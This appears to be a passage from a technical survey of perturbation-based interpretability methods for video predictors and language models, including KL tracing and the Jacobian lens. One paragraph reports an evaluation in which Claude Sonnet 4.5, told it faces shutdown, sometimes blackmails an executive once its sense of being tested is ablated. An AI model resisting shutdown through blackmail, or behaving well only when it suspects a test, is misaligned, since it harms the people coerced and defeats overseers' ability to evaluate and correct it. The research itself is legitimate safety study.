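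The difficulty is training the MLP without labelled motion. Stojanov and colleagues add a second predictor, which has to reconstruct frame two from frame one and the flow estimates for a set of points, without any patches of frame two. Correct flow estimates reduce its error, so they train the second predictor and the MLP together on this error. During training, a smooth approximation replaces the argmax so that gradients can pass through.

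At test time they also average over several random sets of visible patches and zoom in repeatedly on the estimated location. The table below gives the average error in pixels on real videos from the DAVIS dataset.

| Setting | Red square | Green square | Learned mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 pixels, one set of patches, no zoom | 23.5 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| 512 pixels, three sets, two zooms | 18.3 | 12.7 | 9.7 |

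In the simpler setting, a plain green square had a slightly lower average error than the learned mark, although the learned mark put a few more points close to their true positions. The learned mark was clearly better only when combined with the refinements. The full version, with ten sets of patches and four zooms, had an error of 8.7 pixels. Stojanov and colleagues compare this with 23.5 for the original method, but that method used the red square without any refinements, so only part of the improvement is due to learning the mark.

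Showing the predictor more patches of frame two makes the prediction sharper and the difference image cleaner, but also makes it more likely that a visible patch covers the mark's destination. With three sets of patches and two zooms, the error was lowest (9.4 pixels) when the predictor saw 20% of frame two, compared with 10.5 at 50% and 13.2 at 2%.

A learned mark weakens the argument that the response comes only from the frozen predictor. The MLP takes as input an encoding that already includes the visible patches of frame two, so the mark can depend on the motion. The MLP cannot simply insert the displacement into the output, because the displacement still comes from the peak of the difference image. But the accuracy of the estimate depends partly on the MLP, which learned from a large amount of video how to obtain a clear response.

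### Comparing predicted distributions

A predictor trained to minimise squared pixel error outputs an average of the possible futures. When the visible patches leave the motion uncertain, this average is blurry and the mark fades into the blur. Generative models avoid this by sampling one possible future, but two samples from the same input can differ.

Kim, Aw and colleagues (2025), in *Taming generative video models for zero-shot optical flow extraction*, get around this by comparing the predicted probabilities before any sampling takes place. They use LRAS, a model with 7 billion parameters that divides a frame into patches and predicts a probability distribution over codes for each patch. In their method, called KL tracing, they add a small white spot to frame one and calculate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the clean and perturbed distributions at every patch of frame two:

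KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v))

Here P is the clean distribution, Q the perturbed one, and the sum runs over all codes v. The patch with the largest divergence is the estimated destination.

To see the advantage, suppose each patch has only two possible codes, and the mark changes their probabilities at its destination from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. Independent samples from the two distributions would still have the same code 58% of the time, giving a pixel difference of zero. The KL divergence is 0.9·log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23 with natural logarithms. At an unrelated patch where the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 in both runs, the samples differ half the time, but the divergence is zero.

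Kim and colleagues found that the mark sometimes failed to appear in the generated image but still changed the probabilities at the right place. On a 3% subset of the DAVIS benchmark, using probabilities instead of pixels reduced LRAS's average error from 8.5 to 5.1 pixels.

They also tried the pixel version on two well-known video generators. The error was 74.8 pixels for Stable Video Diffusion and between 35.4 and 66.6 for Cosmos, depending on how much of frame two they provided. These results don't show that the generators lack information about motion. Stable Video Diffusion generates each frame from a global code, so a local mark can get lost or change distant parts of the picture. Cosmos predicts patches in a fixed order from top left to bottom right. Given only the top 10% of frame two, it mostly repeated frame one. Given all of frame two, it reproduced the frame without the mark,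 as a good predictor might, since the true frame contains no mark.

Kotar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, use KL tracing as one step in a training cycle. They extract flow, depth and object outlines from the model, convert these into new tokens, and continue training on sequences that mix them with ordinary video. They call the extraction step causal inference because they intervene on the first frame and measure the effect. This is accurate if the effect means a change in the model's prediction, not in the filmed scene. After such a cycle, the model has trained on flow directly, so reading flow from it is weaker evidence about what video prediction alone teaches a network.

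### Accuracy and occlusion

TAP-Vid is a benchmark for following points through video. In its main test, a method receives a point in the first frame where the point is visible and has to find it in each later frame, which may be dozens of frames away. The table gives results on DAVIS. "Near" is the average share of points within 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels of their true positions.

| Method | Training | Average error (pixels) | Near (%) | Occlusion accuracy (%) |
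|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | labelled synthetic video | 25.3 | 54.4 | 66.4 |
| SEA-RAFT | labelled synthetic video | 20.2 | 58.7 | 66.3 |
| SMURF | no labels | 27.3 | 44.2 | 59.2 |
| GMRW | no labels | 20.3 | 54.6 | 76.4 |
| Doduo | no motion labels | 13.4 | 48.5 | 47.9 |
| CWM, red square | no labels | 23.5 | 26.3 | 76.6 |
| Opt-CWM | no labels | 8.7 | 64.8 | 80.9 |
| KL tracing | no labels | 11.2 | 65.2 | 74.6 |

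Opt-CWM and KL tracing track points in these real videos better than the specialised methods. Part of their lead comes from the long gaps between frames, which RAFT and SMURF were not designed for. When Stojanov and colleagues fixed the gap at five frames, the average error was 1.2 pixels for Opt-CWM and 1.4 for both RAFT and SEA-RAFT. The supervised methods were slightly ahead on the benchmark's combined score for position and occlusion.

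The results are less impressive on Kubric, a synthetic dataset that resembles the training data of the supervised methods. Opt-CWM had an average error of 4.6 pixels, against 4.7 for SEA-RAFT, but SEA-RAFT placed more points near their true positions (85.1% against 80.0%). GMRW had a lower average error than both, 3.2 pixels, but it was trained on Kubric. In the evaluation by Kim and colleagues, KL tracing had the lowest average error, 5.1 pixels, but SEA-RAFT again placed more points near their true positions. The two papers give different Kubric scores for the same baselines, so Opt-CWM and KL tracing can't be safely compared on this dataset.

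The mark also helps detect occlusion. If another object covers the point in frame two, the mark should disappear, leaving only a weak, diffuse response. Stojanov and colleagues take the highest value in each of ten difference images and classify the point as hidden if these values average below 0.05. Averaging the images first would be less reliable, because peaks in slightly different places would partly cancel out. Kim and colleagues instead apply a threshold to the KL divergence.

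A weak response may also occur because the point left the frame, a visible patch covered the destination, or the predictor ignored the mark. Accuracy is a poor measure of occlusion prediction because most points in the benchmark are visible. The red square gets 76.6% accuracy, more than KL tracing, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is only 18.2 out of 100, compared with 60.7 for Opt-CWM.

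These scores do not show that response readout is better than direct readout, because none of the baselines in the table is a probe trained on the same predictor's hidden states. The closest comparison is with DiffTrack, which tracks points without a perturbation by matching queries and keys inside a video diffusion model. It placed 46.9% of DAVIS points near their true positions, but it reads a different network.

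The perturbation methods also use far more computation than a dedicated flow network. With ten sets of patches and four zooms, Opt-CWM needs around 100 forward passes for a single point. Stojanov and colleagues therefore used its estimates to train a network with the SEA-RAFT design. The new network's error on DAVIS was 17.5 pixels. This was twice Opt-CWM's error but lower than that of the original SEA-RAFT, which was trained on labelled synthetic video.

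All five papers on this approach come from overlapping groups at Stanford. Kotar and colleagues' flow scores are the same figures as those for KL tracing, so they do not count as a replication.

### Noise inside video diffusion models

Perturbing a hidden state can show more about where in a network a computation takes place. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) perturbed hidden states in three video diffusion models, which generate video by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps. Each step is a pass through a transformer, whose layers they call blocks.

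They first used probes to test whether the blocks contain information about physical plausibility. The test videos came in pairs, one physically possible and one impossible, for example because an object vanishes. They ran the generation process backwards on each video, from the finished video towards noise, and recorded the hidden states of every block. On average, a linear probe on the states of WAN, the smallest of the three models, classified 81% of videos correctly. Probes on the compressed video that the transformer receives as input scored 50%, which is chance.

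They then perturbed one block at a time while the model generated a video. The perturbed state is

h + α · σ(h) · ε

where ε is random Gaussian noise, σ(h) is the standard deviation of the numbers in that token's state, and α sets the strength. They added noise at every generation step, ran the finished video backwards through the model, and used the probes to judge how implausible it looked. The response is the change in this judgement relative to a video generated from the same starting noise without the perturbation.

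The probe worked best in different blocks from those most sensitive to noise. In WAN, which has 30 blocks numbered from 0, the probe worked best at block 22, but noise had the greatest effect around blocks 3 to 5. CogVideoX was also most sensitive in its first few blocks, while the probe worked best at block 21. LTX was sensitive near both ends and less so in the middle, where the probe worked best. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the models establish physical structure early and that it becomes easiest to read later.

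A simpler explanation for much of this is that early noise passes through more blocks, so it has more opportunity to disrupt every aspect of the video, including its physics. In WAN, noise added after block 3 passes through 26 more blocks, while noise added after block 27 passes through only two. The sensitivity of LTX's late blocks does not fit this explanation, but it might reflect damage to fine visual detail. One could control for overall damage by adjusting the noise at each block to cause the same loss of image quality, then comparing the effects on plausibility.

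Using a probe to score the videos adds another uncertainty. The probe was trained on clean test videos and may score an unusual or damaged video as implausible even if nothing impossible happens in it. Its accuracy also depends on how the researchers obtain the hidden states. When they ran WAN backwards in 20 steps instead of 100, the recovered noise still reproduced the video with a mild loss of quality, but the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. If noisy videos are harder to run backwards accurately, this could affect their scores. Human ratings of the generated videos, or measurements of the objects' paths, would provide an independent check.

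Random noise disturbs all the information in a state at once, so a large response does not show that the block stores physical knowledge.

### Hidden edits that have to produce a future

A more specific test is to edit a network's hidden state and check for a predicted consequence. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, did this in a recurrent network that predicts the motion of two discs in a box. The discs can collide, and a simulator provides the correct outcome for any starting condition. The network's hidden state is a vector of 192 numbers.

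Liu and Chen wanted to change the velocity of one disc by editing this vector once. In their training data, pairs of sequences share the same history until a certain moment, when one velocity component changes in one of the two. They recorded the resulting differences between hidden states and used singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to obtain a small set of directions U. The edited state is

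z* = z + Uc

A separate linear map predicts the coefficients c from the requested change and the discs' true positions and velocities. After the edit, the network predicts the next 12 steps without new observations or further corrections.

Such a rollout tests an edit more strictly than a change in a single prediction does. If a disc moves 0.1 units per step faster, it should be 1.2 units further along after 12 steps, provided it hits nothing. If it hits the other disc, it should do so earlier, which also changes the other disc's path. An edit that affected only the next output would not produce these later changes. Liu and Chen also compared the edits with random ones and with edits meant for a different target. These controls serve the same purpose as the wrong memories in the earlier video experiments.

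Of the numbers of directions Liu and Chen tested, four was the smallest that met the success criteria they had set in advance. The same four directions worked for requests to change both velocity components of one disc, although Liu and Chen had derived them and fitted the linear map using only changes to single components. The procedure also passed their replication rule, which required success in at least two of three newly trained networks, but each network needed its own directions.

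Editing the four directions starts the change in velocity, but the effect spreads to the rest of the 192-dimensional state within one step, and the network needs the full state to carry the change forward. The edit therefore doesn't show that the network stores velocity in four numbers. The training data also included sudden velocity changes, which may be why the network can handle them. A network trained only on undisturbed motion might respond differently to a similar edit.

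The experiment also tests writing to the state rather than reading from it. The linear map receives the discs' true positions and velocities, so the researchers don't have to recover them from z. Success shows that the network's later computation treats a certain change in z as a change in velocity, which is stronger evidence of use than a probe could give.

Edits to a disc's position failed the controls for specificity. The network must track position in some form to predict where the discs will be, so the failure more likely reflects the limits of a single low-dimensional edit than a lack of position information in the network.

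## Reading language models through an averaged Jacobian

In 2020, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies a language model's final matrix to the states of earlier layers. That matrix normally turns only the last layer's state into word scores. The method works well near the output but often returns meaningless fragments further back, possibly because earlier layers represent a concept along different directions than the last layer does. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a correction for each layer so that the decoded prediction matches the model's final output.

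Hernandez and colleagues, also in 2023, used derivatives to read factual relations, each of which requires its own linear map. For the relation "plays the instrument", they averaged the Jacobian of the object's representation with respect to the subject's over a few examples. The resulting map gives "trumpet" for "Miles Davis".

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to everything a model might output in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, has one map per layer and works for any word that is a single token. They developed it at Anthropic and tested it mainly on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

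### From Jacobians to words

Let h be the hidden state at position t in some layer, and z the final state at the same position or a later one, t′. Gurnee and colleagues compute the Jacobian ∂z/∂h by backpropagation for a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, and average:

J = average of ∂z(t′)/∂h(t) over all texts and all positions t ≤ t′

To read a new hidden state, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's own last steps:

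lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

where norm is the final normalisation and W the final matrix. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. Replacing J with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

Suppose that states have two dimensions and that the final matrix reads "web" from the first and "spider" from the second. A hidden state in a middle layer is h = (2, 0.5), so the logit lens ranks "web" first. The later layers, however, largely exchange the two dimensions. With Jacobians from only two contexts, the average is

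J = ½ · ([0, 1; 1, 0] + [0.2, 0.8; 0.6, 0.4]) = [0.1, 0.9; 0.8, 0.2]

where semicolons separate the rows. Then Jh = (0.65, 1.7), and "spider" comes first.

Once J is available, reading a state takes one matrix multiplication. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, ten texts were enough for the J-lens to beat the logit and tuned lenses, and more texts brought modest gains. For Sonnet 4.5, they took z from just before the last layer because including that layer sometimes made the readings noisier. *REVEAL* (2026), a study of AI agents that uses ready-made lenses, points out that the official code sums over later positions instead of averaging. For texts of equal length, summing only multiplies J by a constant (64.5 for 128 tokens), which the normalisation removes.

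Each token also has a direction in every layer, v = Jᵀu, where u is the token's row in the final matrix. Ignoring normalisation, the token's score is v·h. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), v is also the direction in which a small step raises the token's score fastest, on average across contexts. This is because a small step d raises the score by g·d in a context with gradient g, so the average increase is the average gradient dotted with d. In any single context, another direction may raise the score faster.

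### A direct readout made from responses

The researcher perturbs the network only to construct J. Reading a state then requires only a normal run, with no response to measure, so the J-lens is a direct readout in practice. It resembles a linear probe whose weights come from derivatives instead of labelled examples.

We can also regard Jh as a linear prediction, based on slopes from other contexts, of how the network would respond if the researcher added a second copy of h to h. This perturbation is as large as h itself, so the Taylor expansion doesn't guarantee that the prediction is accurate. Experiments are needed to determine whether the readings mean anything.

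Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over other contexts to isolate the model's general tendency to output a word. A Jacobian from one prompt would mix that tendency with how that prompt uses the concept. A high rank for "spider" therefore means that states like this one typically push the model towards outputting "spider", now or later, but it does not show what the state does in the current prompt.

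### Finding unspoken steps

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must identify the spider without naming it. In the middle layers, the J-lens ranked "spider" highly, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49, and 21, 42 and 49 reached the top J-lens rank in that order as depth increased. Activation patching located the same steps at the same depths.

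To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, including two-step questions, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. They counted how often each lens placed the concept among its top k tokens in at least one layer, for a range of k. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step questions and word associations and larger on the other four. The tuned lens did worst and found almost none of the concepts in the word association and rhyme sets.

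The tuned lens fails to find the model's intermediate steps here because it is so good at predicting the output. On a question about the colour of a planet, it ranked the answer, "red", first from 38% of the model's depth onwards, while the J-lens's top-ranked word went from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The tuned lens is the best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the J-lens is mostly worse than even the logit lens.

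### Swapping concepts

If the direction for "spider" carries the concept that the model uses, exchanging it for the direction for "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6. To make the exchange, the experimenter writes the hidden state as

h = a·v(spider) + b·v(ant) + rest

and swaps the coefficients a and b, leaving the rest unchanged. For example, let v(spider) = (1, 0, 0), v(ant) = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3, 0, 2). The coefficients are 3 and 0, the rest is (0, 0, 2), and the swapped state is (1.8, 2.4, 2). Gurnee and colleagues did this at every position over a range of layers, and the model's top answer did change to 6.

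Across 50 two-step questions, the swap made the predicted new answer the model's top-ranked output in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the model's depth. This counts against the explanation that the swap works only because the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8", since both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

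Another experiment tested whether the model uses the same direction for a concept when answering different questions about it. For example, the researchers replaced France's direction with China's in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent. Across sixteen questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. In most failures, the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens before the swap, so the model may have represented it along another direction.

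Any good representation of a concept might have worked as well as the J-lens directions did. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues derived concept vectors without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts about each concept and subtracting a baseline. They split each vector into a combination of a few J-lens directions with positive weights (its "J-space" part) and a remainder, and swapped the two parts separately. In one task, the model had to think of an item from a category and name it, and a swap counted as successful if the new item entered the top five outputs. The other task used 90 two-step questions, and a swap counted only if the new answer came first.

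| What they swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens coefficients held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part contained only 6–7% of the variance of the concept vectors in the naming task, and roughly 10–15% in the other task. The naming result is less surprising than it looks because the researchers built the lens from effects on output words, so its directions should influence which word the model outputs. They also scaled both parts to the same size, which made the J-space part about four times stronger relative to the remainder than it naturally is. The two-step questions are better evidence because the model has to compute something from the concept to answer them.

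The last row of the table suggests that even the remainder acts mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into J-lens directions. When the researchers prevented this by fixing the relevant coefficients at their original values, most of the remainder's effect disappeared.

### Present without effect, used without appearing

For passages in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when the task was to name the passage's language. When the task was to name a famous author in that language, the swap changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish after the swap, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The results were similar over eight passages. A J-lens reading, like a probe's, can therefore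 be correct but play no part in the current task.

A model can also use information that the lens does not show. Sonnet 4.5 can break lines of text at a consistent width, which requires tracking their length. When it did this on eleven passages, number words almost never appeared in the lens output, and a swap that raised any count in the forties to the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and in one example the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

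### Suppressing what the lens finds

Gurnee and colleagues also tried removing the part of the state along each of the ten most active J-lens directions, at every position over a band of layers. They kept directions for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, since removing those would have damaged the output directly.

When the ablation covered the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions dropped to near zero. Multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given text were almost unaffected. Performance on summarisation, translation, analogies and recalling trivia fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered at once, presumably because it could then store intermediate results in the text. On ordinary text,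 the ablation disturbed most next-token predictions far less than answers to the two-step questions, so it did not impair the model generally.

They interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning, which depends on J-lens directions, and automatic processing, which does not. The pattern is suggestive, but they acknowledge that they cannot predict whether a new task will depend on these directions, so for now the division mostly restates the results. They also compare these representations to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, without taking a position on whether models have subjective experience.

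Ablation can also target a particular idea. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant that learns it is about to be shut down and finds material for blackmailing the executive responsible. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the scenario. With the directions for a list of such words removed, the model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. It still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds, so its suspicion was only one reason it behaved well.

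### Layers where the lens fails

In roughly the first third of the network, J-lens readings are mostly noise. The scores across the vocabulary have a nearly random distribution, and the directions for different tokens collapse into a small subspace. Readings are useful from about 38% to about 92% of the network's depth, after which the lens mainly shows the next token. Even in the useful range, some readings make no sense to a human reader.

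The early failure may mean that these layers contain no concepts that the model could put into words, or that the J-lens cannot read them. An experiment that does not use the lens gives some evidence that the network itself changes at this depth. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the input vector of a country's name with a weighted mixture of two countries' vectors, then measured where the resulting hidden state lay between the states for the two pure inputs. In early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly as the weights changed. From about 38% of the depth onward, it stayed near one country's state and then jumped to the other's. Earlier layers could still contain concepts in a form that an average Jacobian misses.

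### Which directions survive averaging

An average Jacobian can differ from every Jacobian that went into it. Suppose that one context amplifies the first of two directions by 1 and the second by 0.1, and another context does the reverse. The average amplifies both directions by 0.55, which neither context does. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and found that the pattern of amplification in the average differed visibly from the patterns in the individual Jacobians.

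They then asked which directions the average favours. Let K be the Jacobian from a state in context c to the final state τ positions later, and let v be a direction of length 1. They define three quantities:

a = average over c and τ of ‖Kv‖

ρ_τ = (average over c of ‖average over τ of Kv‖) / a

ρ_c = ‖average over c and τ of Kv‖ / (average over c of ‖average over τ of Kv‖)

The magnitude a is the typical size of the response. The lag coherence ρ_τ is 1 if the response stays the same at all later positions, and the context coherence ρ_c is 1 if it is the same in all contexts. Multiplying the three makes the intermediate terms cancel:

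‖Jv‖ = ρ_c · ρ_τ · a

The direction that J amplifies most has the largest product, and each later direction maximises the same product among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. With invented values, the formula gives these weights.

| Direction | a | ρ_τ | ρ_c | Weight in J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest effect, steady everywhere | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Large effect, varies a lot | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
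| Large effect, sign depends on context | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The lens fails completely in the last row. Suppose v marks a statement as true, and the model has to answer "yes" to true statements in half of all contexts and "no" in the other half, where the prompt asks for reversed answers. Moving the state along v changes the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores by +A in half of the contexts and by −A in the rest. The average is (A − A)/2 = 0, so the J-lens does not detect v, although v has an effect of size A in every context. If the effect is positive in 75% of contexts, the average is 0.75A − 0.25A = 0.5A, and the lens understates the effect by half.

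Perturbing the state in any one of these contexts would reveal the full effect. Averaging the squared response would also reveal that v matters, since the square is A² in both cases. But it would lose the sign, so it would not show which word v promotes. A researcher who knew about the opposite day could fit a separate lens to each kind of context.

The product formula holds for any network because its terms cancel by definition. Researchers need to test whether they can predict the three quantities, and therefore the order of the directions, from the structure of a task.

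### A test with hidden Markov models

Ostrow and colleagues tested this with hidden Markov models, random processes whose true state is only partly observable. Each had three hidden variables that moved independently around rings of two or eight places. At every step, the next token either revealed the variables or showed nothing, so a good predictor had to store the last observation. They derived the three quantities for a Bayes filter, which is the optimal predictor. They then trained two-layer transformers on the same sequences and applied the J-lens to them.

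To vary the magnitude, they gave the variables different chances (0.8, 0.9 and 0.95) of continuing undisturbed at each step. An observation of a more persistent variable stays useful for longer. In every training run, the J-lens ordered the variables as predicted.

To vary lag coherence, they let the variables move by 0, 2 or 4 places per step on a ring of eight. A variable that moves by 4 places is on the opposite side of the ring after each step, so its influence on successive predictions alternates in sign. For variables that are otherwise alike, the weight in J is proportional to

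1 / |1 − r·e^(iθ)|

where θ is the rotation per step and r the share of the influence that remains after each step. If r = 0.8, the weights are 5 for the still variable, 0.78 for the one that moves by 2 places, and 0.56 for the one that moves by 4. The transformers showed the predicted order in every run in the first layer they examined, and in all but one run in the other.

The test of context coherence included the failure case above. The preceding token determined whether an observation appeared unchanged or flipped to the opposite side of the ring. For one variable, flips occurred half the time, so its context coherence should have been zero. The J-lens again put the variables in the predicted order, but this variable's context coherence was much higher in the transformers than in the Bayes filter. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to learn representations whose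 effects don't depend on context. If so, complete cancellation may be rarer in practice than the theory allows, but a single toy task is weak evidence for that.

They also predicted how persistent a still variable must be to overtake a moving one in the lens. The prediction was exact for the Bayes filter and off by up to 0.07 for the transformer.

Nobody has yet measured whether the concepts that the J-lens finds in large models have high coherence, but the theory fits some of Gurnee and colleagues' observations. When they told Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" ranked first in the lens's output over a range of layers, and a topic that persists throughout a sentence should have high lag coherence. The theory is also compatible with the finding that J-lens directions account for at most 10% of the variance of hidden states, but it doesn't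 predict this, because Ostrow and colleagues prove that the directions J selects can explain any share of the variance.

For information that changes from word to word, such as syntax, they propose a modified lens that multiplies the Jacobian at lag τ by e^(−iωτ) before averaging. A suitable ω makes the alternating terms add up instead of cancelling. The modified lens picked out the moving variables in the toy task, though they show results from only one training run.

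### The lens as a regression

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain the lens differently. Suppose a researcher wanted the best linear prediction of y, the average of the present and later final states, from the hidden state h. Least squares gives the slope matrix

W* = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

By Stein's lemma, the average Jacobian equals W* exactly if h has a Gaussian distribution and y is a smooth function of h. On this account, Jh is approximately, apart from a constant, the best linear forecast of the states from which the model will produce its present and future words.

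The average slope and the least-squares slope can differ when h is not Gaussian. For y = h³, both are 3 if h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If h is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average slope is 1 and the least-squares slope is 0.6. Ostrow and colleagues object that the hidden states of transformers are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

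Yan and colleagues anticipate this and derive a formula for the gap. Even without the gap, a linear forecast would miss any curvature in the later layers. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output, which may be another reason the lens fails early on. The two theories conflict less than the objection suggests, because the product formula describes the average Jacobian whether or not that Jacobian is close to a regression. The least-squares account adds an interpretation of the readings, but it is least reliable in the early layers, where the logit lens most needs correcting.

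Yan and colleagues also measured which pairs of positions contribute most to the average, and found that a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to a near neighbour, especially in late layers. Others involved a few positions that influenced many positions or were influenced by many. Ostrow and colleagues' formula starts at a lag of one position, so it leaves out the effect of a state on the output at its own position.

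Keeping only the largest Jacobians improved some readings. On six kinds of task, Yan and colleagues counted the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept was among the top ten words. The average count rose from 18.7 with all the Jacobians to 22.1 with the largest 20%, and fell to 16.5 with the largest 1%. On two-step questions, however, the count fell slightly, from 16.6 to 16.4. The measure counts the places where a lens shows the right concept but does not penalise wrong ones, so a higher count does not necessarily mean a more accurate lens. Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

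### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it cannot name a concept that takes several tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) illustrates this with a sentence describing the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. Before answering "event horizon", Llama-3.1-8B should infer a black hole, but the lens shows only "black", in eighth place, which could equally begin "black coffee". Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" would not solve the problem in general, because the sum is the same for "hole black".

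Gurnee and colleagues' own extension, the template lens, starts from a list of about 12,700 words. For each word, Claude writes passages that lead up to it without using it. The word's direction is the average hidden state at the end of these passages, after some statistical correction. Replacing Tchaikovsky's direction with Beethoven's changed the composer's nationality in the model's answer from Russian to German, but swapping the first fragments of the two names did not.

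Gong and colleagues generate candidate phrases instead of using a fixed list. Their Concept Lens takes promising first tokens from the J-lens and has the model complete them into phrases, given the original prompt. It then places each phrase in a standard text, records the hidden states that follow it, and converts these into a direction to compare with the state under study. To check the directions, they split 500 single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". In 98.0–99.8% of cases, the direction derived from the two pieces matched the original word's J-lens direction better than any other word's.

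Gong and colleagues tested the whole method on 2,400 sentences, each with an unstated multi-token concept, in five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The method placed the right concept in the top ten in at least one middle layer for 36.6% of sentences when it started from the J-lens and 54.5% when it started from another token-level lens, the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. When they added the correct phrase to the candidates by hand, the success rate rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%, so most failures occurred because the method never proposed the right phrase.

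The proposals draw on the prompt text as well as the hidden state. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly in 89.9% of cases, so they can often work out the phrase from the text. Comparing the proposals with the hidden state is meant to filter out plausible phrases that are absent from it. Swapping the derived directions also shifted the models' answers towards the replacement concepts. This is better evidence than the rankings are that the directions correspond to something the models use.

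Even with longer phrases, a lens outputs an unordered list. A reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" cannot tell whether the model has linked the number to the legs or merely has all three concepts active at once.

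## How language models respond as a perturbation grows

The Jacobian lens relies on derivatives, but perturbations that visibly change a model's output are often too large for a derivative to predict their effect. Researchers trace how the response changes with the perturbation's size by fixing a direction, increasing the perturbation in steps and recording the response at each step.

### The range where linear response holds

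Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026) ran such sweeps on GPT-2 in *Transformer Field Theory*. They treat the residual stream as a field, in the physics sense, over layers and token positions. Most of their quantities have more familiar names. Their sensitivity field is the gradient of the output with respect to each hidden state, and their Green function is the Jacobian from one hidden state to a later one.

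In the main test, the prompt lists countries with their capitals and ends with "The capital of Spain is". The recorded quantity is the logit of "Madrid" minus the logit of "London". At the last token in layer 7, they add εv to the hidden state, where v is a fixed direction, and measure the response R(ε). The nonlinearity is

|R(ε) − sε| / |sε|

where s is the slope of the response close to ε = 0. If s = 2 and the response to ε = 0.5 is 1.15, linear response predicts 1.0 and the nonlinearity is 0.15.

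Linear responses also add up, so perturbing along two directions at once should have the same effect as the sum of the separate perturbations. The superposition error measures the failure of this rule:

|R₁₂ − R₁ − R₂| / (|R₁| + |R₂|)

where R₁ and R₂ are the separate responses and R₁₂ is the joint one. If the separate responses are 1.0 and −0.4 and the joint response is 0.5, the error is 0.1/1.4, or about 0.07.

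Both errors stayed mostly below 0.20 in a limited range around zero and increased outside that range. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez drew the 0.20 level as a visual guide. The nonlinearity can also look large at very small ε, but only because the formula then divides by almost zero.

These figures come from one layer, one position and one pair of directions. At other sites, the gradient predicted some sweeps well and others poorly. A value of ε that is safe at one site may not be safe at another, because its effect depends on the norm of the hidden state.

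Linear response should also carry from layer to layer, since the Jacobian across two consecutive stretches of the network is the product of their Jacobians. To test this, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez perturb an early state, add the resulting change at a middle layer to an unperturbed run, and compare the later layers of the two runs. If they added the exact measured change at every position, the two runs would be identical from that layer on, and the error would be zero for a perturbation of any size. The test is therefore informative only if they add a first-order estimate of the change, as their procedure specifies for the linear version. The error is lowest for perturbations of intermediate size and rises for large ones.

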